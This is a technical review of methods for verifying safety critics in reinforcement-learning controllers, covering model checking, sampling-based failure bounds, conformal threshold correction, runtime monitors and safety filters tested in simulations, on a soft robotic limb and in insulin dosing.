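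With the policy fixed, the program builds only the states that the policy can reach. The sepsis study gives this as a reason to train a policy and then verify it. Storm can also compute an optimal policy directly, but only for models small enough to explore in full.

For continuous variables, the usual remedy is abstraction, which groups many states into one. Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, divide the state space into equal boxes and assign one action to each. When the actions are discrete, they sample five states in each box, run the network on them, and accept an action if the network chooses it for at least four of the five. Otherwise they sample again. To find the next boxes, they compute the region that the system can reach from the current box and include every box that this region touches.

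The number of boxes depended more on which states the system reaches than on how many variables it has. Proving that the cars in a four-car platoon never collide, a problem with seven variables, took 9,721 boxes and 154 seconds. A car on a hill, with only two variables, took 1.2 million boxes and about 45 minutes. For a cart on springs, the program reached its limit of a million boxes, so the proof covers only 24 time steps.

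Rounding outwards to whole boxes adds paths that the real system can't take. A proof for the boxes therefore holds for the system, but a failure may be a false alarm. A pendulum test produced such a false alarm when the added paths violated one of the two properties. The proofs also apply only to the table of box actions, not to the original network, so a robot would have to choose its actions from the table for the proofs to cover it.

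The label p may be true in only part of a box, because Q̂ might be 0.04 in one corner and 0.06 in another. Jin, Wang and Zhang handle such cases by making two copies of the box, one with the label and one without. For G p, the copy without the label counts as a violation, so the formula passes only if Q̂ is at most τ throughout every reachable box. An open-loop verifier can check this box by box.

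### A limit on what programs can decide

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) states that verifying a neural controller with real-valued states over unbounded time is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can settle every such question. This holds even for simple questions, such as whether a deterministic system ever reaches a given set of states.

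The proof for that question builds a system that simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. One real number can hold all the symbols to the left of the reading head. If those symbols, starting with the nearest, are 1, 2 and 1, the number is 0.121. To write a 2 and move right, the system computes (2 + 0.121)/10 = 0.2121. To move back left, it multiplies by 10 and removes the whole-number part. A ReLU network can do both calculations. Deciding whether the system ever reaches its "halt" state is therefore the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case.

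The same argument applies to the formula "always, Q̂ is at most 0.05". If the Q-network outputs 1 in the halt state and 0 elsewhere, proving the formula amounts to proving that the machine never halts. Real computers store a limited number of digits, so they have finitely many states, but far too many to list. The result also doesn't rule out proofs about particular controllers.

Limiting the number of time steps makes the problem decidable for networks and dynamics that are piecewise linear. Bounded CTL allows only formulas with such a limit, for example "on all paths, p holds for the first k steps". A program can check this formula by encoding k copies of the controller and the dynamics as mixed-integer constraints and using a solver to search for a path on which p fails. The Q-network can be included in the same constraints if it uses ReLUs.

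One bad path refutes the formula, so the number of constraints grows only in proportion to k, though solving them can still take exponential time. Refuting "some path reaches the charger within k steps" is harder because it requires checking every path. Three possible outcomes per step give 59,049 paths over ten steps. If a robot makes 50 decisions a second, a proof for ten steps covers only a fifth of a second.

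### Safety without a time limit

Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, prove that some neural controllers stay safe forever. Their program starts with the set of initial states and repeatedly computes a set containing every state the system could reach one step later. If a new set lies inside the union of the earlier ones, the system can never leave that union. If the union also contains no unsafe state, the controller is safe for all time.

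Success depends on the shape of the estimates. In one test, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. Rectangles limit each variable separately, so they lose the connection between the two cars' positions and include crashes that can't happen. Octagons also limit sums and differences of variables, which preserves the distance between the cars. But both cars keep moving down the road, so no new octagon ever lies inside the old ones. Bacci and colleagues solved this with a shape that limits the distance and speeds but ignores absolute positions.

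| System | Controllers proved safe | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, rectangles | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Car following, exact sensors | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Car following, sensor errors up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Cart and pole, steps of 0.001 s | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart and pole, steps of 0.02 s | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

Bacci and colleagues interpret the drop from 20 to 5 as a loss of safety. However, their method is incomplete and had a limit of 300 seconds, so some of the other 17 controllers may be safe even though it did not prove them safe. For the cart and pole, the shape leaves out the cart's position, so the proof shows that the pole stays up but not that the cart stays on a track of limited length.

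They also tried first analysing the network alone to find the range of inputs for which it could choose each action, then using those ranges in the dynamics, but this failed in every case.

The study checks states, not Q-values. An open-loop check that Q̂ ≤ τ throughout the final set of polyhedra would complete a proof of G p, as with the spacecraft's certificate.

### Controllers with memory

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti extend verification to all of LTL and to recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. They use three techniques:

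- Unrolling the system for a fixed number of steps can prove an "eventually" formula or refute an "always" formula.
- A lasso is a path that returns to an earlier state and memory. If the goal is never true along the way, the system can repeat the loop forever, which refutes "eventually".
- An inductive invariant proves "always". The program either expands the initial set until nothing new appears, or starts with all possible states and applies the dynamics until every remaining state satisfies the formula.

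The cart-and-pole tests checked whether the pole always stays within a given angle and the cart within 1 unit of the centre. A policy with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons passed for all four angles tested, in 5 to 12 seconds each. A policy with one layer of 16 failed for all four. With one layer of 32, the program proved the strictest limit, π/40, in 41 seconds, but two of the other three checks ran out of time after 10,000 seconds. A pole that stays within π/40 also stays within any wider angle, so the π/40 proof should have been enough for all four angles.

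In the successful proofs for three of the four angles, the program reports that it started with all possible states and finished at the first step. This is puzzling because those states include a pole leaning at 24 degrees, which can't come within 4.5 degrees of vertical in a single step. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the results need an independent check.

Each pendulum check tested whether the pendulum eventually swings upright. When the controller had one layer of 10 neurons, each check took between half a minute and three minutes. When it had two such layers, three of the four checks ran out of time.

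In a simulated moon landing with wind, the program checked the lander's angle after 1 to 10 steps. At ten steps it took 396 to 553 seconds, about a quarter as long as the best earlier method. An older method timed out from the sixth step onwards. In a test with two and four agents, the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

The policies for the cart and the lander come from Q-learning, so their networks output a predicted Q-value for each action, but every formula in the study concerns positions and angles. Adding the condition Q̂ ≤ τ would be straightforward because the solver's constraints already contain the network. The label for this condition would have to depend on the controller's memory as well as the state, since the same position can produce different predictions after different histories.

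## Evidence from samples and trials

Closed-loop proofs need a model of the system, and most solvers also need the network to be small. When there is no model or the network is too large, engineers run the controller many times and count the failures. That count can support a precise statement, but a weaker one than a proof would.

### What 3,000 clean runs show

Suppose a robot completes 3,000 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were ε, the probability of this result would be (1 − ε)^3000, which is about 5% for ε = 0.1% and lower for higher failure rates. The runs therefore give an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence.

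Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use the general formula, which also allows for failures. If k of N runs fail, one looks for the smallest ε that satisfies

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer when the true failure rate is ε, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is then at most ε. With no failures in 3,000 runs, the 95% upper limit is 0.10%. One failure raises it to 0.16%, and ten raise it to 0.56%.

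Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra runs than lowering the limit on the failure rate. Lin and Bansal set β to 10⁻¹⁶, which leaves practically no chance of an unlucky sample. A limit of 0.1% then takes about 36,800 clean runs, compared with 3,000 at 95% confidence. A limit of one in a million at 95% confidence takes three million clean runs, or 5.7 years of testing if each lasts a minute.

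The limit applies only to starts drawn from the same distribution as the tested ones. Suppose one start in 2,000 has a wet floor, on which the robot always falls. The chance that 3,000 runs include no wet floor is 22%. Even if the limit of 0.1% is correct for the test conditions, it is far too low for a rainy month when one start in ten is wet. The limit also covers only runs of the tested length, so 3,000 one-minute runs don't show what happens in the second minute.

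The same arithmetic works for any yes-or-no property of a run, including whether Q̂ ever exceeded τ. But if the test can detect real failures, it makes more sense to count those, because Q̂ could stay below τ just by being too low.

### Correcting the threshold

Sampled runs can also show how far to tighten a threshold to make up for the network's errors, usually through conformal prediction. Suppose Q̂ predicts a worst-case margin, where a true value above 0 means a violation. One draws 999 starts, simulates each, and subtracts the predicted margin from the true one. A positive difference means the network underestimated the danger.

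If a new start comes from the same distribution, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, whatever the network. The chance that it exceeds the 990th smallest of the sampled differences is therefore 10 in 1,000, or 1%. If the 990th smallest is 0.3, the true margin is at most Q̂ + 0.3 with probability 99%, so the threshold for Q̂ drops from 0 to −0.3.

The 99% is an average over all possible samples. For the sample actually drawn, the formula above applies with k = 9, because nine of the 999 differences are larger than 0.3. At 95% confidence, the chance of an error larger than 0.3 is at most about 1.6%. Lin and Bansal prove that conformal prediction and the counting method reduce to the same guarantee.

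The 1% refers to all starts, but the user cares about those that pass the corrected threshold. If only a fifth of starts pass and all the bad errors fall among them, up to 5% of the passing starts are unsafe. Lin and Bansal avoid this problem by sampling only from the set they want to certify. They run the learned policy from each sampled state and count the failures. Their theorem bounds the share of the set from which even the best controller would fail. Because they count the learned policy's failures, the same argument also bounds that policy's own failure rate, which is more useful.

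An earlier method certified only sets with no failures in the sample, so a few bad predictions could rule out a large region. In a simulation of three cars that must avoid each other, it certified 56% of the state space as at least 99.999% safe. Lin and Bansal's method, which tolerates some failures, certified 81% as at least 99.974% safe.

### A reachability study with 40 state variables

*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) applies this method to networks that estimate the worst-case margin under the best possible controller. Earlier networks were trained only to reduce the residual of the equation that the true margin satisfies. Feng and colleagues also train on approximate margins from a planner, which simulates many control sequences from a state and keeps the best one. In the final training phase, they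 heavily penalise the network for classifying a state as safe when the planner's margin indicates a violation.

The table gives the share of the state space that each network's corrected threshold certifies, with ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶.

| System | State variables | Residual only | Planner's margins only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone moving up and down | 2, plus one parameter | 0% | 0% | 24.6% |
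| Quadrotor near a pillar | 13 | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% |
| Model race car | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Publisher-subscriber system | 40 | 38.2% | not reported | 97.1% |

Sampling works on systems that the solvers can't handle, since the closure proofs stopped at about six variables. For the drone, Feng and colleagues could also compute the true share of safe states, 26.2%, and comparison with that figure shows that the certified set misses few of them. For the race car, the correction was 0.12, measured as distance from the edge of the track.

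On the drone, the network trained only on the residual made predictions that were far too optimistic. Feng and colleagues warn that such networks can be far from the truth even when their training loss is low, and Fujimoto and colleagues found the same weakness in Bellman residuals. Sampling exposed the problem because it compares predictions with what the system does.

The guarantee covers only 1.2 seconds for the drone and 1 second for the other systems. Feng and colleagues also tested the race car's margin as a safety filter in 30 simulated runs of up to 25 seconds, all starting in the certified set. The unfiltered controller left the track in every run, after 36 metres on average, while the filtered one always stayed on the track and covered 187 metres.

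Thirty runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 9.5%. The 0.1% limit can't replace that figure because it applies to one second of driving under a different policy, starting from states sampled uniformly across the certified set. A racing car spends much of its time in unusual parts of that set, at high speed and close to the edge.

### Why samples can't establish "always"

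*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that, in general, no finite number of samples can give a guarantee for all time, rather than for one second or 25 seconds. The paper uses the "probably approximately correct" standard, under which a learner should, after a finite number of interactions and with a chosen probability, output a policy whose chance of satisfying the LTL formula is within a chosen distance of the best possible.

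One example has a waiting state and two actions. With a small probability p, one action leads to a good state and the other to a bad state. Otherwise, both leave the agent in the waiting state. The agent doesn't know which action is which, and the formula it must satisfy is "never enter the bad state". Always taking the right action satisfies the formula with probability 1, while always taking the wrong one satisfies it with probability 0, because an agent that repeats the risk forever is certain to enter the bad state eventually.

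If p is one in a million, 10,000 trials have a 99% chance of showing no change, in which case the agent can only guess. More trials would help for this p, but any number of trials is too few for some smaller p. Formulas whose truth is settled within some fixed number of steps are learnable, but Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that all other formulas have this same problem.

The theorem is about learning a policy, but the argument also applies to checking a finished one. Suppose one controller never lets Q̂ exceed τ and another does so once in a million steps. Their records over 10,000 steps will almost always be identical, yet G p has probability 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

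Yang, Littman and Carbin list ways around the limit, each with a drawback: setting a time limit, accepting a confidence interval that may be uninformative, assuming more about the environment, or changing the objective. One such assumption is that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. If this is known to be true, 3,000 trials of an action will reveal any given transition with 95% probability. But it is hard to know that no rarer transition exists.

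Discounting changes the objective and makes the recurring risk look small here, as it did for the robot with the weak axle. With γ = 0.99 and p at one in a million, the wrong action has a discounted risk of only about 0.0001, so an agent that guesses wrong is almost optimal by that measure. The theorem doesn't apply to the proofs in earlier sections because they start from a model of the system, which already contains the rare transitions.

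### Watching the prediction during operation

A monitor checks the current run instead of predicting future ones. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes three steps for building one: writing the property precisely, designing a component that evaluates it on recorded behaviour, and connecting that component to the system with as little interference as possible. For G(Q̂ ≤ τ), the monitor reads the state and chosen action, runs the Q-network, and raises an alarm when the output exceeds τ.

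Such a monitor needs no model, and it checks the states that actually occur. If a floor is more slippery than assumed and the network's inputs reflect this, the prediction may rise and trigger the alarm, even though a proof based on the wrong model ruled that out. But any error in the network also affects the monitor, as in the five-cell corridor, where the alarm would have come only after the robot fell.

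One could instead monitor whether the estimates are reliable. The 2023 paper does this for systems with finitely many states by estimating the bias and variance of the value function from recorded transitions and comparing both with thresholds. The method works only after the agent has tried every action in every state at least once, which for a safety critic would include unsafe actions such as driving off the edge.

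A monitor can also track costs already incurred. The rule in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adds the discounted cost so far to a discounted, pessimistic prediction of future cost, and switches to a cautious prior policy if the total reaches the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, the discounted cost after 100 steps is 20, and the pessimistic prediction is 10. With γ = 0.99, the prediction is discounted to 3.7, so the total is 23.7 and the agent keeps control. A prediction of 20 would bring the total to 27.3, and the prior policy would take over. The paper proves that this rule keeps the cost within the limit with high probability in every episode, provided the learned model's error bars are reliable.

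### Alarms that come too late

An alarm is useful only if the system can still avoid the unsafe region. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) calls a state irrecoverable if it is not yet unsafe but no sequence of actions can keep the system out of the unsafe region. The paper's example is a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from a kerb. If that car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 31 metres to stop, so even an accurate alarm is too late if it is raised closer to the kerb than that.

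With a discounted critic, the threshold determines how early the alarm can come. For the robot arm, a threshold of 0.8 with γ = 0.99 allows less than half a second of warning. A full second would require a threshold below 0.605. A threshold of 0.05 allows 298 steps, or about six seconds, but it will also stop the arm in many situations that would have ended well.

These figures assume that the failure is certain. If an accident has a 10% chance of happening at a single moment, a perfect critic's prediction never exceeds 0.1 beforehand, so a threshold of 0.8 gives no warning.

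A controller can fail even after an early alarm if its fallback policy is poor. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) trains one policy to reach goals and another to stay safe, and switches between them when the predicted risk crosses set thresholds. In one analysed failure on a simulated cart and pole, the agent switched to the safety policy before any mistake occurred but still failed. The paper attributes this to the goal-seeking policy going to states that the safety policy rarely visited during training. It proposes training the safety policy further on such states.

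### Early trials of safety critics

Srinivasan and colleagues introduced their safety critic in 2020 as part of a two-stage method. The agent first learns an easier version of the task, where failures are tolerable, and trains the critic there. It picks actions with predicted risk just under the safety threshold, so that the critic gets the most data where its decisions are hardest. The agent then learns the real task while the critic blocks actions above the threshold. If every sampled action is above it, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

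In a simulated navigation task, a narrow bridge between two lava pits leads straight to the goal, and random noise disturbs every move. The agent walked around the pits when the threshold was 0.05 and took the direct route when it was 0.2, so the threshold changed its behaviour in the intended direction. However, Srinivasan and colleagues illustrate the two settings with sample paths rather than measured failure rates, so the test doesn't show whether a threshold of 0.2 keeps failures to at most 20% of runs.

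In the navigation task, the agent fell in about 1% of attempts. A simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4, and about three times as often without the critic. In a third task, rotating a cube with a robot hand, the agent with the critic dropped the cube less often than agents trained with any other method, but an agent without a critic did the task better.

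Their safety theorem assumes a perfect critic and training data that cover every state and action the agent meets later. They state that the experiments don't rely on these assumptions, and a robot walking faster than it ever has probably violates the assumption about data. The trials are therefore evidence for the method but don't test the theorem.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, from the same year, trains a critic to overestimate risk. Besides the usual Bellman error, the training objective includes one term that raises predictions for actions the current policy would choose and another that lowers them for actions in the recorded data. The two terms roughly cancel when the policy's actions match the recorded ones, but they raise the predicted risk when the policy would do something new.

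The filter's threshold also depends on the failure rate in the previous round of training. It is the permitted failure rate minus that rate, multiplied by (1 − γ). If the permitted rate is 3%, the previous rate was 1% and γ is 0.99, the threshold is 0.0002. If the previous rate was above 3%, the threshold is negative, and the agent takes the least risky action it can find.

In five simulated tasks with robots and vehicles, this reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. But the theory guarantees overestimation only on average over the states the policy visits, so the critic's value can still be too low beside the pit. The one-sided Bellman condition described earlier must hold at every relevant state.

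### A filter that needed a much stricter threshold

In Sue and colleagues' filter, the agent receives a reward of up to 1 for each safe step, depending on its distance from danger, and a penalty for entering the unsafe region. With the Q-value's sign reversed so that lower is safer, it should be below 0 exactly when the system can stay safe.

A fixed penalty would not achieve this. With γ = 0.99, an agent that collects the full reward for 100 steps and then pays a penalty of 100 has a Q-value of −63 + 37 = −26, which looks safe. Sue and colleagues therefore let the penalty grow with time to cancel the discount. At step 100 the penalty is 273, which discounts to 100 at the start, so the Q-value becomes −63 + 100 = 37.

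In theory, the right threshold is 0. For a point moving along a line, the learned set at this threshold lay entirely inside the true safe set, which is known. In a harder simulation, where a car had to reach a goal behind a forbidden zone, a parameter search chose a threshold of −67.38. The table gives averages over ten training runs, each tested on 100 episodes.

| Controller | Episodes without a violation | Average reward |
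|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 1.7% | 46.4 |
| Earlier risk-sensitive method | 85.5% | 13.4 |
| Large penalty for violations | 100% | −2.1 |
| Lagrangian method | 100% | 2.8 |
| Q-learning filter | 100% | 7.1 |

The filter earned the most reward among the methods with no violations. Reward matters because an agent can stay safe without doing anything useful. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that competing methods often keep costs low by staying in safe regions and never finishing the task.

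A thousand episodes without a violation would normally support a failure rate of at most 0.3%. Here that figure combines results from ten separately trained filters, and it would be too optimistic if the same episodes were used to choose the threshold. When Sue and colleagues applied the filter to four policies it hadn't been trained with, three had no violations and one had violations in 1.2% of episodes. They attribute these violations to randomness in the filter's own actions.

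They then tested the filter on a soft silicone limb that bends when wires inside it heat up. The limb had to stay within 30 degrees, but the best simulator they could train had a typical error of about 15 degrees. The filter kept the limb within bounds through a 33-second sequence of movements, but only with a threshold of −90. If γ is 0.99, the lowest possible Q-value is about −100, so the filter accepted only actions it rated almost perfectly safe.

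The theorem sets the threshold at 0 for an exact Q-value, but the learned Q-value needed a threshold of −67 in simulation and −90 on hardware. A proof that Q̂ stays below 0 would therefore have been of little use for this limb. Sue and colleagues acknowledge that the filter has no guarantee when the Q-value is inexact. They chose the thresholds by trial, without the kind of statistical correction that Feng and colleagues compute.

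### Avoiding what the model doesn't know

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* trains its filter inside a learned model of the system. The model is an ensemble of networks, and the method treats a prediction as unreliable where the networks disagree. Training penalizes the filter equally for entering a failure state and for entering an unreliable region. The agent then collects real data under the filter's protection. As this data improves the model, the reliable region grows and the filter becomes less strict.

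At run time, this filter uses a network that outputs a boundary dividing the available actions into allowed and forbidden ones. The Q-value serves only to train that network, so the filter doesn't compare it with a threshold when choosing which actions to allow.

In simulation, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than three baselines: one that penalises expected cost, one that learns a similar filter from real failures, and one with no safety method. The tasks were a cart and pole with four state variables and a walking robot with 17. On the cart and pole, each of the ten training runs had at most one failure. These counts exclude any failures that occurred while collecting the initial data the method requires.

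*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* also checks its model. On two slices through the cart and pole's state space, the model's one-step error was below 0.01 for every tested action in the reliable region. The closure proofs needed this kind of number to allow for model error, but a grid of test points only estimates it. The paper therefore presents its method as an approximation to a rigorous filter, whereas the filters described earlier were formally verified.

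### Risk gating for insulin doses

*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that chooses an insulin dose every three minutes from the last 24 minutes of glucose readings and doses. One network predicts the near-term risk of each possible dose, and five others predict its long-term reward. The controller rules out doses with a predicted risk above 0.25. It judges each remaining dose by the highest of its five reward estimates when the risk is low, and moves towards the lowest as the risk rises. If every dose is ruled out, it picks the one with the lowest predicted risk.

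The simulated trial included ten virtual patients and lasted 14 days. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and Safe-PPO adds safety measures to it. The planner tracks a probability distribution over the patient's hidden state.

| Controller | Adults: time in range | Adults: time too low | Adolescents: time in range | Adolescents: time too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gating | 82.0% | 4.2% | 71.6% | 11.2% |
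| PPO | 77.3% | 2.2% | 65.7% | 13.8% |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0% | 1.9% | 66.3% | 13.3% |
| Planner | 74.4% | 11.6% | 56.9% | 10.0% |

Risk gating kept glucose in range for longest. But low blood sugar is the more immediate danger, and in adults risk gating caused about twice as much of it as PPO, which has no risk filter. The differences between controllers were also small compared with the variation between patients. Under risk gating, the standard deviation of time in range was at least 12 percentage points.

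In a simulated navigation task with hazards, the same design had an average safety cost of 37, compared with 110 for PPO. Two of the other safe methods had lower costs, 26 and 6, but both had negative rewards.

### Do critics underestimate risk?

Filtering actions by predicted risk tends to select those whose risk the critic underestimates. Suppose ten actions each have a true risk of 0.10, and the critic independently estimates each at either 0.04 or 0.16 with equal probability. Its errors average zero, but the chance that at least one estimate is 0.04 is 99.9%. A filter that searches for an action with an estimate below 0.05 will then accept one whose true risk is 0.10. The 2023 paper on run-time verification describes the same effect for rewards, where optimisation favours actions whose value is overestimated. It recommends choosing the policy with one part of the data and evaluating it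 with another.

Taking the highest of several predictions makes it less likely that one low estimate will make an action look safe. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four cost critics and uses the larger estimate from two randomly drawn critics as the training target. If each critic independently underestimated cost 20% of the time, both would do so only 4% of the time. In practice, the critics learn from the same data and can make the same errors, and the paper calls the method a heuristic. *Safety Modulation* (2025) instead adds a penalty to its critic's training to prevent overestimation of risk. That may help an agent explore, but it makes underestimation more likely.

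Liu and colleagues compared the predicted risk at each step with the risk computed afterwards from the actual glucose response. The average error was 0.0001, and the two values fell on the same side of the 0.25 threshold in 98.12% of steps.

The remaining 1.88% of steps were mostly missed risks, however. The predicted risk was above the threshold in 47.60% of steps and the realised risk in 49.27%. Together, these figures imply that the predictor missed a risk in about 1.78% of all steps and raised a false alarm in about 0.11%. Misses, the dangerous errors, were therefore about 17 times as common as false alarms, although the predictor was almost exactly right on average. It missed about 3.6% of the risky steps.

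Liu and colleagues explain that the realised risk comes from the controller's own risk formula, not from an independent clinical standard, so the comparison can't reveal an error in the formula. If the figures refer to the doses the controller actually gave, no available dose met the threshold in nearly half of the steps, because the controller exceeds the threshold only when no dose meets it. The requirement "always, predicted risk is at most 0.25" would fail almost at once.

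Averages over all steps also hide what happens in rare states. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* points out that training minimises an error weighted by how often each state occurs, so a learned Q-value is generally more accurate in common states. A good controller rarely enters dangerous states, so its critic gets little data about the states where accuracy matters most. The method compensates by starting many simulated runs shortly before earlier failures. Removing both this feature and the extra starts from successful runs increased failures on the cart-pole task.

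No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report directly how far a safety critic's predictions fall below the true failure rate in states that were rare in training. Ordinary testing can't measure this gap because it includes too few runs in those states. If a kind of state appears in one run in a thousand, 3,000 runs contain about three examples. If all 3,000 runs are free of failures, the overall failure rate is at most 0.1% at 95% confidence, but the three examples only show that the rate in that kind of state is at most 63%. To get a tighter limit, testers have to start runs in the rare states deliberately and report those results separately.
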